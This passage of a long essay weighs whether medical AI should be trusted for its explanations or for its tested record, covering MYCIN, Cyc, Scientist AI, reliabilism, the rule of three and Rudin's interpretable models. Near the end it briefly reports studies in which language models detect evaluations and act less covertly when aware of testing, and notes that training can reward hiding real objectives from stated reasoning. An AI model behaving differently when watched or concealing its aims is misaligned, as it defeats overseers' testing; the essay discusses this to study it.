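Clancey found a gap in MYCIN's explanations when he tried to teach medical students with its rules. One rule reads: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The reason is that the drug ends up in developing bones and can blacken a child's permanent teeth. But MYCIN contained nothing about bones or teeth, so a student who kept asking why would get no explanation beyond the rule itself.

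MYCIN could faithfully explain its decisions but couldn't justify its rules. If a specialist had given the programmers a bad rule, a doctor could have used WHY and HOW to find it, but nothing in the program would have helped her see that it was bad. Clancey later recalled labelling his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He came to think it would have been more accurate to call them representations of what three named doctors knew.

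The program couldn't justify the order of its questions either. It tried rules in numerical order, and they were numbered in the order somebody had entered them. A student who wanted to know why it considered one type of meningitis before another would not have found a medical reason in that order.

Physicians have the same trouble. Clancey reports that when he and his colleagues asked them to justify rules they followed every day, they very often couldn't, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't reporting conscious steps. He doesn't think this makes them bad doctors. The steps that lead from tetracycline to black teeth are the same for every child, so a doctor doesn't need to go through them each time. But someone who knows about the teeth can also tell when to break the rule, for example when a child has a life-threatening infection and no other drug will work.

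Researchers soon tried to fill the gap. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) describe a prototype that reasoned from causes and adapted its explanations to the user. Clancey's team wrote a program that restated the conditions in 40 of MYCIN's meningitis rules as steps in the story of an infection. For example, it explained a rule about alcoholism by stating that alcoholics are more susceptible to infection and can breathe organisms from the mouth and throat into their lungs.

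Clancey doesn't recommend rewriting MYCIN so that it always reasons from causes like these. Many steps in the causal story can't be observed, and doctors often infer them from the diagnosis. A student who reasons from first principles every time is also slow. Clancey found that experts go from symptoms to a diagnosis by loose associations, then use the causal story to check that everything fits. If he is right, a good chain of reasons may often be a test that a decision must pass, rather than how anyone reached it.

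### Cyc and the demand for first principles

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, ask for what MYCIN lacked. They list 16 abilities that a trustworthy general AI should have, starting with explanation. A user should be able to keep asking "Why is that?" and get more fundamental answers each time, until the answers reach first principles or given facts. The system should also have a source for every fact and rule of thumb it used. Lenat and Marcus concede that people rarely hold each other to this standard, but point out that it is normal in science and for important decisions about a family's health or finances.

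Doug Lenat spent about four decades on Cyc, a system meant to work this way. His staff wrote tens of millions of statements by hand, mostly common-sense generalisations like "animals have heads", which took about 2,000 person-years. They wrote them in formal logic so that a program could derive the consequences. In one example, a person sees their daughter take her first step, and the question is whether the person is smiling. The program assumes that the person is *not* smiling and looks for a contradiction:

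1. A daughter is a child, and people love their children, so this person loves her.
2. People who see an event know who is doing what, so this person knows that she is walking.
3. A first step is a significant accomplishment, so this person knows that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
4. That makes people happy, and happy people smile, so this person is smiling.

The last line contradicts the assumption, so the program rejects the assumption. When asked why, it gives these steps. Lenat and Marcus call the result a strong argument and not a proof, because some parents cry instead. They also warn that a long chain of steps can lead to a false conclusion even when each step is usually true.

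Cyc therefore looks for arguments on both sides and tends to favour the more specific. Lenat and Marcus give the example of Fred, a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. If most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most people in Vitoria speak Basque, Cyc should conclude that Fred speaks Basque at home. The reasoning is valid, but most people in Vitoria speak Spanish at home, so anyone who took the example as fact would reach the wrong conclusion. A source for each premise would let a sceptical reader find the false one.

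Recording the chain of reasons also makes it easier to correct old mistakes. Lenat and Marcus want a system to revise its earlier answers when new information arrives and, in critical applications, to tell people that it has done so. Suppose a hospital laboratory discovers that its analyser gave false readings all day on Tuesday. If the software had recorded its premises as well as its conclusions, it could list every warning that relied on one of those readings, and the staff would not have to guess.

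A chain of reasons can also lead to new evidence. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, researchers had found extremely noisy statistical links between mutations and diseases, and Cyc searched for causal chains that could explain them. One chain ran from a mutation through a protein and about ten further steps to early-onset osteoporosis. It implied that the patient should have slightly raised levels of active vitamin D, a prediction that researchers could check in the patient database but could not have drawn from the statistical link alone.

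All this is slow, partly because ordinary language is so expressive. "Every Swede has a king" means that they share one, while "Every Swede has a mother" doesn't. People also talk about what one person believes another is planning. Simple formats such as knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things, are fast but can't express much of this. Cyc's logic can, but nobody has found a general method of reasoning in it at a tolerable speed. Lenat says in a footnote that his team switched off Cyc's general theorem prover after more than a million queries in a row had timed out when they reached it.

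Cyc now gets its speed from over 1,100 specialised reasoners. One works out chains of locations in advance, so Cyc can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way without going through Texas and the Earth. When Cyc is still too slow, its staff show its reasoning to human experts and ask how they avoid so many steps. Cyc has therefore needed the kind of shortcut that Clancey found in doctors. Lenat and Marcus say it still produces a complete trace for every argument.

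They give no error rate for those arguments, and Lenat was describing his own company's product. They also admit that Cyc's knowledge is often not broad or deep enough, and suggest combining it with language models. In an early experiment, the Cyc team asked GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date into Cyc's logic, and the translation mistakenly had the date touching the object. Language models have improved much since GPT-3, but someone still has to check that the formal version means the same as the original.

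### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes that neural networks produce the chains, so that people wouldn't have to write everything by hand. Its "Scientist AI" would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories about what causes what, and another, the inference machine, would use them to estimate how likely an answer is. Explanations would be statements in ordinary language or mathematics, to which the system could assign probabilities. Users could question any part of an explanation and get a more detailed one, as with MYCIN's HOW, but without being limited to rules that somebody had typed in.

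The system would score an explanation's coherence by the probability that all its statements are true together (their joint probability). Suppose an explanation contains the statements "the patient takes an ACE inhibitor" (70% likely) and "the patient stopped all his medication last week" (30% likely). A reader might accept either statement, but they can't both be true, so their joint probability is zero.

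An explanation can score very well without being good, for example by listing a few true but irrelevant facts about the hospital car park. Adding a statement can never raise the joint probability, so the score also favours short explanations over complete ones. Bengio and colleagues also want an explanation to reduce uncertainty about the answer, which helps with the problem of irrelevant facts.

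They also want the system to keep "X is true" apart from "someone wrote X". The difference matters in the ibuprofen case, because a medication record may list a drug that the patient has stopped taking. The inference machine would treat the truth of X as one possible cause of somebody's having written it, alongside others such as the writer's intentions. In an invented example, 70% of similar patients take an ACE inhibitor. The record lists one for 95% of those who take it and for 30% of those who don't. If the record lists it, the probability that the patient takes it is:

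```
      0.70 × 0.95
-------------------------  =  0.88
0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.30
```

A chain of reasons that treated the record as fact would start from 100% confidence in it. MYCIN did something similar when it treated the doctor's answer about the dye as certain.

Bengio and colleagues expect that the inference machine's quick answers will often be more precise than its explanations, but they concede that these answers "will generally remain uninterpretable", like most answers from human experts. They compare the machine to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but relies on fast intuition when pouring a glass. The user could ask for explanations in ever greater detail, but Scientist AI would mainly provide justification, meaning reasons why the answer is likely to be right, and not necessarily a description of how the network reached it.

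Bengio has since founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is developing the design. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues add a component called the Explainer, which suggests statements that bear on a question. The main network, the Predictor, then estimates the probability of the answer given those statements. The system repeats this with several samples of statements and averages the results. If three samples gave a 90%, an 80% and a 40% chance that ibuprofen would harm the patient, a simple average would be 70%. The system can show the user the statements along with the averaged probability.

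This ties the explanation to the answer more closely than if a separate program had written the explanation afterwards. But a user who read only the most persuasive sample would miss the one that lowered the probability. The Predictor is an opaque network, so the user can't see why it judges that a particular set of statements makes the answer 90% likely. The system can also skip the Explainer and answer directly.

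The theorem in the paper is about how likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor, and it doesn't address how good the explanations are. It assumes that training never rewards the Predictor for the effects its answers have on the world, and that dangerous Predictors are rare among those that training could produce. Under these and some further assumptions, the probability of ending up with a dangerous one is small. The idea is that serious harm would take many wrong answers that fit together, and nothing in the training favours such a pattern. Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous Predictors are rare, and much of the result's practical value depends on this. The theorem doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data, or misuse of the system.

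Other parts of the design are still proposals. The paper describes what the software that separates "someone claimed X" from "X" would have to do, but provides no finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the work, mentions experiments that would test the assumptions but reports no results. The announcement also says that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, whereas the paper says that competitive predictions depend on separate assumptions. Neither document offers evidence that a person who questioned such a system would catch more of its errors.

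### Answering for a decision

Besides the practical case for chains, there is a moral one. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Kevin Baum, Susanne Mantel and colleagues worry that nobody may be properly responsible when AI advice leads to harm. The developers may have been unable to foresee the case, and it makes no sense to blame the software. One remedy is to put a person in charge of each decision, but people are responsible for what they do only if they are in a position to understand it. Baum and colleagues conclude that the person in charge needs an explanation of the system's recommendation, preferably one that gives reasons for and against it.

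The argument is strongest when the person and the system disagree. If the doctor thinks ibuprofen is safe for her patient and the software warns against it without giving a reason, she can follow the warning or overrule it, but she has no reasons to weigh against her own judgment. If the patient later asks her to explain her decision, she can only say whether she trusted the software. If she could see the tree of reasons, she might notice that the warning depends on the premise that he takes a diuretic, which he stopped taking a month ago. She could then overrule the warning and say exactly why.

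"The software is right more often than I am" is also a good reason for a doctor to follow it, and Hardwig would probably accept it. But it supports a general policy of following the software, and the hospital, which chose the software, is in a better position to answer for that policy than she is. It doesn't help her notice that a particular patient is an exception. If she has no way to notice exceptions, she isn't really in charge of the decision, even if her name is on the form. The same is true when a hospital prints excellent reasons next to every warning but gives her ten seconds to read them, which mostly leaves her to take the blame for mistakes.

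Warren von Eschenbach's *Transparency and the Black Box Problem* (2021) also argues that trust requires transparency, but it recommends improving the wider system of people and institutions in which the AI operates, because methods for explaining neural networks still leave them opaque to most people. Patients already rely in a similar way on doctors whose reasons other experts can check.

### Where a chain may stop

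An old objection to demanding reasons is that each reason would need a further reason. If a doctor should not accept an AI system's warning without a reason, it seems she should not accept that reason without another one. Ancient Greek sceptics argued that anyone who tries to justify a belief must go on giving reasons forever, argue in a circle or stop at something unsupported. Philosophers call this Agrippa's trilemma.

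Clancey met the first of these in practice when he found that the steps behind a medical rule can be split into finer steps without any obvious limit. Explaining the tetracycline rule, for example, soon requires the theory of chemical bonds. Coherence scores like the one proposed for Scientist AI don't remove the difficulty, because the statements in a well-constructed lie can also fit together. The remaining option is to stop at some premise, and the objection is that any stopping place is arbitrary. If a chain of reasons rests on something nobody has justified, it is hard to see why it deserves more trust than the conclusion alone.

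The best reply is that a chain may stop at a claim the listener has independent reasons to accept, meaning reasons from outside the chain that she would have whatever its conclusion. In the ibuprofen case, the doctor can accept a filtration rate of 28 because the laboratory regularly tests its analyser on samples with known values. She can accept that the drug combination is risky because a committee with no stake in this patient's case has reviewed the research. If the same AI system had filled in the laboratory result or written the guideline, these premises would not be independent and the reasoning would be circular.

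The sceptic can question the independent reasons as well. In *Problems of Knowledge* (2001), the philosopher Michael Williams answers that a doubt needs reasons too. People are entitled to many of their beliefs by default, and lose the entitlement when somebody raises a specific problem. For example, a doctor should look again if someone points out that the patient's condition is changing quickly, so the filtration rate may be misleading. She doesn't have to look again because someone asks how she knows that anything is true. This won't satisfy a determined sceptic, but a hospital only needs a way to find the premises that are likely to be wrong.

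On this reply, the right place to stop giving reasons depends on who is asking. A pharmacist may accept a premise that a kidney specialist would challenge. Clancey makes a similar point about teaching, where an explanation satisfies students once it connects with something they already know. For example, an explanation can stop at the fact that people don't want black teeth, because nobody asks why. But a satisfying explanation can also be wrong, as another of his examples shows. Medical students long learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". The sign is real, and the phrase makes it easy to remember, but biologists have discredited the explanation. Students stopped asking because the explanation was familiar, which they mistook for a sign that it was sound.

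The reply is awkward for anyone who thinks a tested record is never enough for trust. The doctor trusts the laboratory's analyser because it has given the right answer on samples where the answer was known, not because she has seen its reasons. So at least some of the premises at the end of her chain of reasons rest on a tested record. She might then wonder why she couldn't trust the warning as a whole on the same basis.

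A defender of this view can answer that the analyser does one narrow job, which the laboratory can test thousands of times. A patient may have an unusual mixture of illnesses and drugs that the software has never been tested on, so its record on other patients may not apply to him. With a chain of reasons, the doctor can reach a verdict on a new case from premises that have each been tested many times in old ones. This is probably the best argument for the view, but it covers only the premises. The steps that join them may also be new, and somebody has to check them.

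## The view that a tested record is enough

A doctor could judge the software that warns her against ibuprofen the same way she judges the laboratory's analyser, by its record. If the software's earlier warnings proved right for thousands of similar patients, she has good reason to act on this one, whether or not anyone can show her the software's reasons. People who hold this view think reasons are one way to find out whether a decision is likely to be right, and that counting right and wrong answers is a more direct way.

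### Computational reliabilism

Alvin Goldman's theory of reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. He compares such a process to a good espresso machine. If a good cup came from a reliable machine, the next cup will probably be good too, which isn't the case after a lucky cup from a bad machine.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply this to computer simulations. A simulation can run through far more steps than anyone could check, so a researcher who insisted on checking them all could never believe the result. Under what they call **computational reliabilism**, a researcher is justified in believing the result if it comes from a reliable simulation, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They list four sources of evidence for that:

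- verification and validation, which test whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match measurements of the real world;
- robustness analysis, which tests whether models built in different ways give the same result;
- the history of successful and unsuccessful implementations of the methods used;
- expert knowledge, which goes into the assumptions and into judging whether a result is credible.

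Durán and Formanek cite two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy as an example of robustness. One followed individual people and the other moved whole populations between regions, yet their predictions of when the epidemic would peak were close. Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation stronger evidence than expert knowledge, which can be idiosyncratic, but they have no measure of how much each source should count.

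Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extend the argument to medicine. They imagine a system called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses, and argue that staff are justified in trusting a dose because the system is reliable. They also question the usual way of making an opaque model transparent, which is to add a second program that displays the variables that mattered. Users can't see how the second program works either, so they have to trust its display. This is a good objection to that kind of explanation, but it doesn't apply to MYCIN, which printed the rules it had run, or to a tree of reasons that a pharmacist can check without knowing where it came from.

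Reliabilism also leads to a regress. In Goldman's version, people can be justified in believing the results of a process without knowing that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek also require researchers to have reasons for thinking their tests are reliable, because scientists have to defend their tests in practice. This produces a chain of reliable processes, and they admit in a footnote that they can't say where it ends. Both views therefore need a stopping place, but the reasons in this chain concern the software, while those in the ibuprofen tree concern the patient.

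A reliable result also doesn't settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups would say they were putting safety first.

### When accuracy is not enough

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) argues that a good score on test cases is not enough to make a system reliable. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It had an AUC of 0.954, meaning a 95.4% chance of giving a randomly chosen criminal a higher score than a randomly chosen non-criminal. Durán treats this as 95% accuracy, which is a different measure. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels and retrained the network, it did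 no better than chance, so the original network had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs.

Durán objects that crime is a legal and social category, and that no accepted body of knowledge connects it to the shape of a mouth. He therefore thinks nobody is justified in believing the network's output, however accurate it is. This is an odd position for a reliabilist, because it demands something close to a chain of reasons connecting the output to accepted knowledge. If the network could really pick out criminals among strangers, its record would be evidence, however uncomfortable. More likely, the two sets of photographs differed in some irrelevant way. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, in their case study *Criminal Machine Learning*, suggest that the network had learned to detect smiles. A reliabilist can reject the network simply because its record comes from photographs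 that don't test whether it can identify criminals.

Other writers sympathetic to reliabilism also think trust requires more than accuracy. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) hold that an AI system can produce justified outputs without understanding the truth, as long as its outputs reliably track the truth. But they want trust in AI agents to rest on falsifiability and good intellectual conduct as well as demonstrated competence.

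A system's record may also hold only where it was tested. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments, and Durán contrasts its success in the United States with its performance in South Korea and Denmark, where only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. Agreement with local doctors is a rough measure of whether advice is right, but a Danish hospital couldn't assume that the system would perform as well there as it had in the United States.

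### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that medicine already relies on records in this way. Doctors gave aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and psychiatrists still aren't sure why lithium stabilizes mood. When people know little about the underlying causes, London argues, explaining a result can matter less than producing it and confirming that it is right. He would limit each AI system to the tasks for which it has been validated.

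Medicine also has examples of good reasons leading to bad treatment. In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that patients with many extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. They also knew that the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those beats, so it made sense to prescribe them. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) reported a randomised trial in which 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, against 26 of 743 on a placebo. Both premises were true, so a doctor who checked them would have found nothing wrong.

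Opaque software can pass the same kind of trial. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to two groups for breast screening. In one group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, a neural network scored each scan and sent most to a single radiologist. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *The Lancet* that 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group developed cancer between screenings, against 1.76 in the other group. This shows that the AI method was no worse, but not that it was better. The method also greatly reduced the number of readings. A woman deciding whether to accept this kind of screening learns more from those figures than from an explanation of how the network scores scans.

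Doctors may undervalue such evidence. London complains in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability at diagnosis and prediction, and underestimate statistical methods. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) reviewed 136 studies that compared expert judgment with statistical methods, and found the statistical methods about 10% more accurate on average. Experts did substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies.

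The comparison with aspirin is limited, however, because a drug trial tests what happens to people who take the drug, while most evaluations of medical AI test whether a model's predictions match old records. Nobody would license a drug on that basis. London's argument therefore supports relying on trials like the Swedish one much more than it supports relying on a high accuracy score.

### Why an honest explanation can fail

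Some people favour relying on a tested record because they doubt that explanation is always possible. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which explanation can fail even when both sides are rational and honest and have knowledge in common.

The model represents what someone knows as a network. Each concept is a node, and a link joins two concepts that fit together. To explain a new concept, the explainer has to find a concept the listener already shares and show a path of links from it to the new one. Suppose an engineer wants to explain a random forest, a model that combines the answers of many decision trees, to a doctor. He could start with second opinions, which she knows well, but he might not think of them before the consultation ends.

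The explainer doesn't know which concepts they share, so he tries them one at a time. Truong and colleagues make this as easy as they can. The two sides want the same thing and communicate perfectly, every concept in the explainer's network links to every other, and the listener accepts any path, however long. If the explainer has N concepts and shares K of them with the listener, the expected number of attempts is:

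```
   N
-------
 K + 1
```

An explainer who has 300 concepts and shares 10 of them with the listener needs about 27 attempts on average. If they share 50, the explainer needs about six. An explainer who has 3,000 concepts but still shares only 10 needs about 273. Greater expertise therefore makes explaining harder unless the number of shared concepts grows with it.

Each attempt takes time, and each failure is evidence that the two have less in common than they hoped. Suppose the listener starts by treating every amount of overlap as equally likely. The first attempt then has a one in two chance of working. After one failure the chance is one in three, after two it is one in four, and so on. If an explanation is worth ten minutes of her time and each attempt takes a minute, she should give up after nine failures, when the chance has fallen to one in eleven, even though there may well be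 a shared concept they haven't reached. A listener who starts out confident that they share a fair amount should keep trying for longer, because a few failures hardly change her estimate and leave fewer concepts to try.

Truong and colleagues conclude that people may always have to take some AI outputs on trust, and recommend that developers build verifiable track records in particular fields. But they call trust "an inferior substitute for explanation", because someone who merely accepts a conclusion can't connect it to the rest of what they know, and so can't adapt it to a new case or pass it on properly. They also warn that a language model could win people's trust with glib, spurious explanations, and that people might then ask for fewer explanations.

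The model shows that time can run out before an explanation is finished, but how often this happens depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Its explainer also searches without guidance from the listener, whereas a real listener can say what she already knows. The model also leaves out third parties, such as a pharmacist who checks reasons that the patient can't follow.

### Whether people meet the same standard

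*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that critics of opaque AI apply a double standard. People often misreport the causes of their own choices, and nobody can look inside a judge's head to see how she decided on a sentence. Courts and employers accept explanations given afterwards in terms of beliefs, aims and reasons. Zerilli and colleagues think regulators should ask for the same kind of explanation of software's decisions, and shouldn't demand an account of its inner workings that no person could give of their own. Durán and Jongsma make the related point that doctors are responsible for their use of MRI scanners, although few could fully explain how one works.

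This argument supports tested records less than it might seem to. A judge would satisfy no one if she refused to give reasons and said only that higher courts rarely overturned her. If software should meet the same standard as people, it should give reasons too. The argument does undermine the demand that those reasons be faithful to how it made the decision.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) defend that demand with three replies. In critical fields, people can check a person's account against direct evidence such as official documents and licences, but they often accept a model's chain of thought without checking it this way. Training can also reward a model, deliberately or by accident, for keeping its real objectives out of its written reasoning, whereas people aren't normally trained to separate what they think from what they say. Finally, law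 and morality forbid examining people's brains to test their honesty, but researchers may examine a model's internals, so it is reasonable to ask that its stated reasoning match what they find.

The first reply is a reason to check AI explanations, but testers can cross-examine software more thoroughly than any human witness. For example, they can submit the same ibuprofen order a thousand times, changing one fact each time. The last reply depends on tools for examining models, and Barez and colleagues concede that current tools often don't scale to the most advanced models. The reply about training is harder to answer, but it is a problem for tested records too, because a system that has learned to hide its objectives may behave well in tests.

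Software can also repeat a mistake on a larger scale than a doctor can. A doctor with a bad habit harms only her own patients, and colleagues with different habits may notice. If 500 hospitals use the same software, it will make the same mistake in all of them.

### How many clean cases it takes

Suppose testers run the ibuprofen software on n cases and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

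```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
        p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
          ≈ 3/n
```

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Cases without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 33 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

To show that the software fails less than once in 10,000 cases, a hospital needs about 30,000 cases without a failure. If one failure occurs, it needs about 47,000 cases, and if two occur, about 63,000.

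When failures are very rare, the amount of testing needed becomes impractical. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they kill no more people per mile than American drivers, who caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

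The formula also works only if the test cases come from the conditions in which people will use the system. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has an unusual combination of illnesses. A test on 30,000 patients would include only about 30 of them, and even 30 cases without a failure could not rule out a failure rate of nearly 10% in that group. The hospital could truthfully report an overall failure rate below 1 in 10,000 while the software failed nearly one in ten of these patients.

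The cases in a record may also not be independent. Thirty thousand warnings about 300 patients are much weaker evidence than one warning about each of 30,000 patients. And when the developer releases a new version, part of the old record is about software the hospital no longer uses.

### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a case in which more test data of the same kind would not have helped. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. It had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method.

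Another of the models learned if–then rules that people could read, including one that linked asthma to a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so the researchers looked for the reason. They found that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where effective treatment brought their death rate below that of other patients. The pattern in the data was real, but a hospital that used it as a reason to send these patients home would have deprived them of the care that lowered their risk.

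A test on past data couldn't reveal the problem. Such a test usually holds back some of the records during training and checks whether the model predicts what happened to those patients. But the asthma patients in the held-back records had also gone to intensive care. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of them die with intensive care and 15% would die at home. A model that gives them a 5% risk is then exactly right on the old records, and testing it on another 30,000 of those records would only make it look more reliable. If a hospital used the model to send 1,000 asthma patients home, about 100 more of them would die.

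The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients, although it was more accurate. They could have corrected for asthma, but they worried that the network had learned similar patterns that nobody knew about. Caruana and colleagues later built a model whose output is a sum of separate effects that doctors can inspect on graphs. It was about as accurate as the opaque methods they compared it with, and it showed that a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, probably for a similar reason.

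### Better trials and monitoring

A reliabilist can reply that the hospitals had tested the wrong thing. They needed to know what would happen if they followed the model's advice, and they could have found out with a randomised trial. Deaths among asthma patients would have risen in the group treated on the model's advice, and the safety board would have stopped the trial.

That is true, but the trial would have found the fault by letting patients die of it, while a doctor found it by reading one line. A safer method is to run the software silently, recording its predictions without showing them to the doctors. Many hospitals do this first, but here it would have missed the fault, because the doctors would have kept sending asthma patients to intensive care and the predictions would have kept coming true.

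Monitoring a system in use similarly fails to reveal some errors. If the ibuprofen software misses a danger, the hospital may later see a kidney injury, but if it gives a needless warning and the doctor follows it, nobody finds out that the patient would have been fine.

Reading a model's rules won't catch every error either. The doctors noticed the asthma rule because they already knew that asthma was dangerous. They might have seen nothing wrong with a bad rule about six laboratory values, and the cardiologists who prescribed encainide would have approved a rule recommending it. A doctor who deletes every surprising rule will also delete some that are correct.

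Recent studies of language models give more reason to test systems under the conditions in which they will be used. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. On their own, the three language models tested identified a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People using those models did so in less than 35% of cases, no better than a control group who used whatever methods they normally would. Neither exam-style questions nor simulated patients had predicted this. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better, but their exam scores alone can't establish that.

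A test in real clinics gave a more encouraging result. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom and colleagues from Penda Health and OpenAI studied 39,849 patient visits in Nairobi. Doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had an AI assistant. Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in how they said they felt afterwards. This is the kind of evidence a reliabilist should want, although both organisations had an interest in a good result.

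Language models may also be able to tell when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested how well models could sort 1,000 transcripts into tests and real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, against 0.92 for people. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that models were less likely to act covertly when they were aware of being tested. For such a model, 30,000 clean test cases would bound the failure rate in tests, but the failure rate in use could be higher. The laboratory's analyser doesn't pose this problem, because it can't tell a control sample from a patient's blood.

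## Whether an explanation must report the cause or only prove the conclusion

Suppose the doctor reads the case against ibuprofen, checks all four branches and changes the prescription. She later learns that the software issued the warning because of the patient's bed, and that his kidneys played no part. One colleague tells her the hospital deceived her. Another says she got what she needed, because the case was sound and she had checked it herself. Both want software to give reasons, but the first wants the reasons that produced the decision, while the second will accept any that show it is right.

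### Models that people can read

The surest way to get the real reasons for a decision is to use a model simple enough to read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should build models that are interpretable by design instead of adding explanations to opaque ones. These models have a restricted form, such as a short list of rules, so that people can follow them.

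She objects to added explanations mainly because they have to be wrong somewhere. Such an explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. If it matches the original in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and the user can't tell which those are.

A model that imitates another can also match its outputs while using different factors. Most programs that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. All three are correlated in the data Rudin has studied, so a second model could imitate such a program quite well using race. A black defendant given an explanation based on that model would read, wrongly, that the program had counted his race against him. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a proprietary risk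 score used in American courts. ProPublica fitted its own model, which included race, to the scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin says COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history, but she can't be sure because the formula is secret. The philosopher Boris Babic, in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, compares added explanations to a court clerk saying that a judge refused parole because the prisoner wore an orange shirt.

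Rudin's alternative to COMPAS fits in four lines:

```
IF       age 18–20 and male                 predict arrest within 2 years
ELSE IF  age 21–23 and 2–3 prior offences   predict arrest
ELSE IF  more than 3 prior offences         predict arrest
ELSE                                        predict no arrest
```

No person wrote these rules. An algorithm called CORELS searched for the list with the lowest value of:

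```
share of training cases misclassified  +  λ × number of rules
```

The number λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule has to reduce error by at least one percentage point to be included. On data from Broward County, Florida, this list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the COMPAS forms will contain an error. With 130 entries and independent errors, the share would be 73%. A defendant could check the short list against his own record in a minute.

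The list would show him exactly why the program predicted his arrest, but not that being male and nineteen is a good reason to keep anyone in jail. The pneumonia rule about asthma described how its model made predictions just as accurately, and following it would have killed people.

### The dispute over accuracy

Rudin rejects the common assumption among researchers that readable models are less accurate, at least for data that already come in meaningful columns, such as age and number of arrests. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the models, noticing problems in the data and fixing them.

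The tie with COMPAS is weaker evidence than it looks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand rather than with machine learning. But Rudin also reports that standard machine learning predicts rearrest about as well as interpretable methods do, and the readable pneumonia model roughly matched the opaque models it was compared with.

Images, sound and language are harder. The computer scientist Finale Doshi-Velez, on the same panel as Babic, said complex models can be more accurate in some fields, and gave images and audio as examples of data that people can't easily summarise. Rudin accepts that neural networks brought major gains in computer vision, but thinks developers can build some interpretability into them without losing accuracy. Barez and colleagues describe attempts to set most of a language model's weights to zero so that researchers can trace what remains. The resulting models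 perform worse than ordinary ones of the same size, and making them large enough to catch up is currently impractical.

Rudin is probably right about credit scores and bail, but her argument is much less useful to a hospital that wants software to read free-text notes. She suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs as well. She also offers a weaker rule that would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. The weaker rule seems better because it would produce the evidence needed to settle the dispute one task at a time.

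### Four conditions for a faithful explanation

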